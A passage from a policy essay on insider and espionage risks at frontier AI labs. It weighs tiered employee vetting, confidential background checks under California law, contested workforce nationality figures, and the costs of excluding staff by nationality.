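Questions about business ties would have covered much of what Linwei Ding did outside Google. He hid his Chinese companies from Google, so he might well have lied on a form, but a false answer would have given Google a clear reason to act once it learned the truth. OpenAI would have learned less from screening Abdulrahman Alfozan, whose reported contacts with a Saudi fund and a Saudi minister may never have been secret.

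The definition is also very broad. An engineer who phones her mother in Shanghai every Sunday has continuing contact with a Chinese national. If a lab counted those calls against her, it would flag nearly everyone with family in China and would in effect be screening by nationality. It would learn more by asking about private payments, contact outside work with officials, and companies she has a stake in.

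Just Security proposes matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person's access could cause. For most employees, the lab would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists. People who use unreleased models or run tests on weapons and hacking would also answer questions about their contacts. The few who could copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards would undergo vetting close to that for a government clearance. It would cover foreign influence and financial vulnerability and continue after hiring. The draft SL5 standard uses a similar scale.

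This approach works only if the lab has already restricted access. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone there who could open its code could see the technical details of many projects, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and a person familiar with the matter said it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. If almost every engineer can see almost everything, the lab has to either vet thousands of people thoroughly or accept that people with access to its most valuable methods are weakly vetted. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) also took the Alfozan case as a reason to control employees' access more tightly.

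Executives would belong in the top tier, but companies often overlook them. 虎嗅网 reports an estimate that about 90% of companies ignore the risk of somebody compromising an executive, and that security teams have no veto. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with a woman who US intelligence officials had reportedly concluded was a Chinese intelligence asset (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That conclusion suggests that vetting only engineers would miss some of a recruiter's most attractive targets, although it does not show that Huang told her any company secrets.

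### Confidential checks in California

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background reports. An employer that orders such a report from a third party must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry covers, get her written permission and let her request a copy.

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer whose organisation works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate. He has a point. If an applicant sent by an intelligence service obtains the report, the service can learn which parts of her cover story failed and prepare the next applicant better.

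The same right protects honest applicants. Suppose an investigator confuses an engineer with someone of the same name who works for a military research institute in China. The engineer can correct the mistake in an afternoon if she can read the report, but otherwise several labs might reject her without her ever finding out why.

Just Security suggests two solutions. Under NSPM-11, a government agency could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state's disclosure rules for a few sensitive AI jobs. Either change would make confidential checks easier but leave a rejected applicant with no report to correct. A reviewer outside the lab with permission to see the evidence could hear her appeal. These appeals would be slow, which is another reason to reserve confidential checks for very few jobs.

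### What the workforce figures count

Arguments for excluding people by nationality often begin with their numbers. Mahmood (2026), director of AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House committee in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American labs and research institutions earned their first degree in China. Just Security also gives a figure of 38%, but for a different group.

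| Figure | Given by | Group counted | What members of the group have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% | Just Security, from CSET | Leading AI researchers based in the United States, July 2023 | Born or educated abroad |
| 38% | Mahmood, from MacroPolo | Top AI researchers at US labs and research institutions | First degree from China |
| 38% | Just Security, from MacroPolo | Researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024 | First degree from China |
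| 72% | Just Security, from MacroPolo | AI researchers educated in China | Work at US institutions |

None of these figures measures the nationalities of a frontier lab's employees, which the labs do not publish. The 70% could include an American who studied in Oxford. The 72% is the share of China-educated researchers who work in the United States, not the share of American researchers who studied in China.

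Mahmood adds that the vast majority of the researchers in his 38% are probably Chinese nationals. He may be right, but a count of first degrees can't establish citizenship. Someone who graduated in Beijing in 1998 and then left may have been an American citizen for years, and the count omits Chinese citizens who took their first degrees in the United States. The figures are reasonably good evidence that American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad, but they don't measure how many of those people would steal.

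### The case for tighter limits

Mahmood called compromised insiders a major security threat at American labs. He argued that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese citizens to cooperate with intelligence work, and that Chinese spies put immense pressure on nationals doing research abroad. Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee also cite the law in asking the government to restrict access to US national laboratories by Chinese nationals, who visited them more than 5,000 times in the 2025 fiscal year (IANS, *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs*, 2026). The senators have introduced the GATE Act, which would limit access by people from adversary countries. Several Trump administration officials have described AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals as a vulnerability, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing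 spies*.

Even a loyal employee can be coerced. An intelligence officer who has no power over an engineer in San Francisco may be able to threaten her parents in Nanjing. She could hand over a training method to protect them, even though she was honest when the lab hired her and wants nothing from the state. A background check would find no debts, lies or suspicious payments. If she had no access to the method, she could not hand it over, and the officer would have less reason to threaten her family.

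The danger is real enough for a lab to plan for, but Mahmood overstates it when he tells Congress that these researchers have "little choice but to comply". A legal duty to comply is not evidence that people do. The Boeing employee refused when Yanjun Xu offered him a paid visit to his father. However, Xu was offering an inducement rather than making a threat, and one refusal cannot show how often people resist. Mahmood gives no figures on how often pressure succeeds.

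His main example is also weaker than he suggests. He told the committee that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted Ding's thefts. But the evidence reported from Ding's trial concerned companies, investors and a talent programme. In August, four months after the testimony, a judge threw out the espionage convictions.

Nationality is a poor measure of exposure to this kind of pressure. An American citizen with parents in Nanjing may be more exposed than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Toronto. A lab could address the threat more directly by giving staff a confidential way to report pressure on their relatives and promising that they will not lose their jobs for reporting it. To do much more, it would need the government's help. Lyons complained to the Senate that companies have to face state intelligence services largely alone, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA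 officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*. The same article notes that China has repeatedly denied stealing intellectual property.

### Excluding 600 people

Suppose 2,000 employees of a hypothetical lab have access to its training methods, and 600 of them share a nationality. A state has recruited three of the 2,000, including two from that group. A member of the group is then nearly five times as likely to be a recruit as one of the other employees with access (1 in 300 compared with 1 in 1,400).

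If the lab excludes the whole group, it removes two recruits and 598 innocent people. It loses 30% of its trained staff, and the third recruit keeps her access. She may be less likely to be caught than before if her managers believe they have solved the problem.

The recruiter can also approach the employees who remain. In the earlier campaign model, a state that approached 20 employees had a 64% chance of gaining at least one recruit. It would have the same chance with 20 of the remaining 1,400 employees if they were equally willing. They might be less willing, because the recruiter would no longer share a language with them or know their families. If their acceptance rate were 3% instead of 5%, the state's chance would fall to 46%. The exclusion would then help, but the lab would have given up 598 honest employees to reduce the state's chance by less than a third.

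Better information would help the lab far more than excluding the group. With no information about an employee, the chance that she is a recruit is 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%. Learning that she belongs to the group raises it to 0.33%. Suppose instead that an intelligence agency gives the lab a recruiter's false name, and the lab finds that he wrote to 12 employees, two of whom are recruits. The chance for each of the 12 is then about 17%. The lab would question 12 people instead of excluding 600, although ten of the 12 would be innocent.

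Questions about conduct fall in between. If they flagged the same two of the three recruits and 5% of everyone else, the lab would have to review about 100 innocent people, but everyone could keep their access during the review. Nobody knows whether real questions would perform this well, especially against recruits whose handlers have coached them on how to answer.

### Lost talent and lost reports

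Excluding people could speed up the transfer of knowledge it is meant to prevent, because they keep what they know. If 5% of the 598 innocent employees took jobs with companies in the recruiting state, about 30 experienced researchers would bring their knowledge there. Even if they honoured their contracts and took no files, their general skill could be worth more to those companies than one stolen method. China actively recruits researchers through programmes such as Qiming, and Just Security argues that treating every foreign national as a presumed risk would push talent abroad.

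The exclusion would also be unfair to the 598 people who had done nothing wrong. A lab cannot justify it by pointing to the nationality of past offenders, because investigators may have looked harder at some groups than at others.

A lab could keep all 600 people and still make them feel like suspects, for example by questioning only them about their travel. That could make them less likely to report a recruiter, and they are the people he is most likely to approach. In the earlier example, where a single report could stop the recruiter, his chance of success tripled when the share of refusers who reported him fell from 30% to 5%. Nobody has measured how suspicion affects reporting at AI labs, but an employee who expects a report to end her career has a reason to stay silent.

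Supporters of tighter limits can reply that nobody needs to lose a job, because a lab could bar the group from one sensitive asset, such as the weights, and let its members do everything else. They can add that governments consider foreign ties when they grant clearances, and that the theft of a frontier model could do enough damage to justify some unfairness. This is a serious argument for restricting access to the weights, because few people need to handle them.

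But if few people need access, the lab has little reason to use nationality as a shortcut. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people. If 20 people had access and the group made up the same share of them as of the whole staff, six would belong to it. The lab could bar those six because of their passports, or it could vet all 20 thoroughly, which would take more work but would also cover the other 14.
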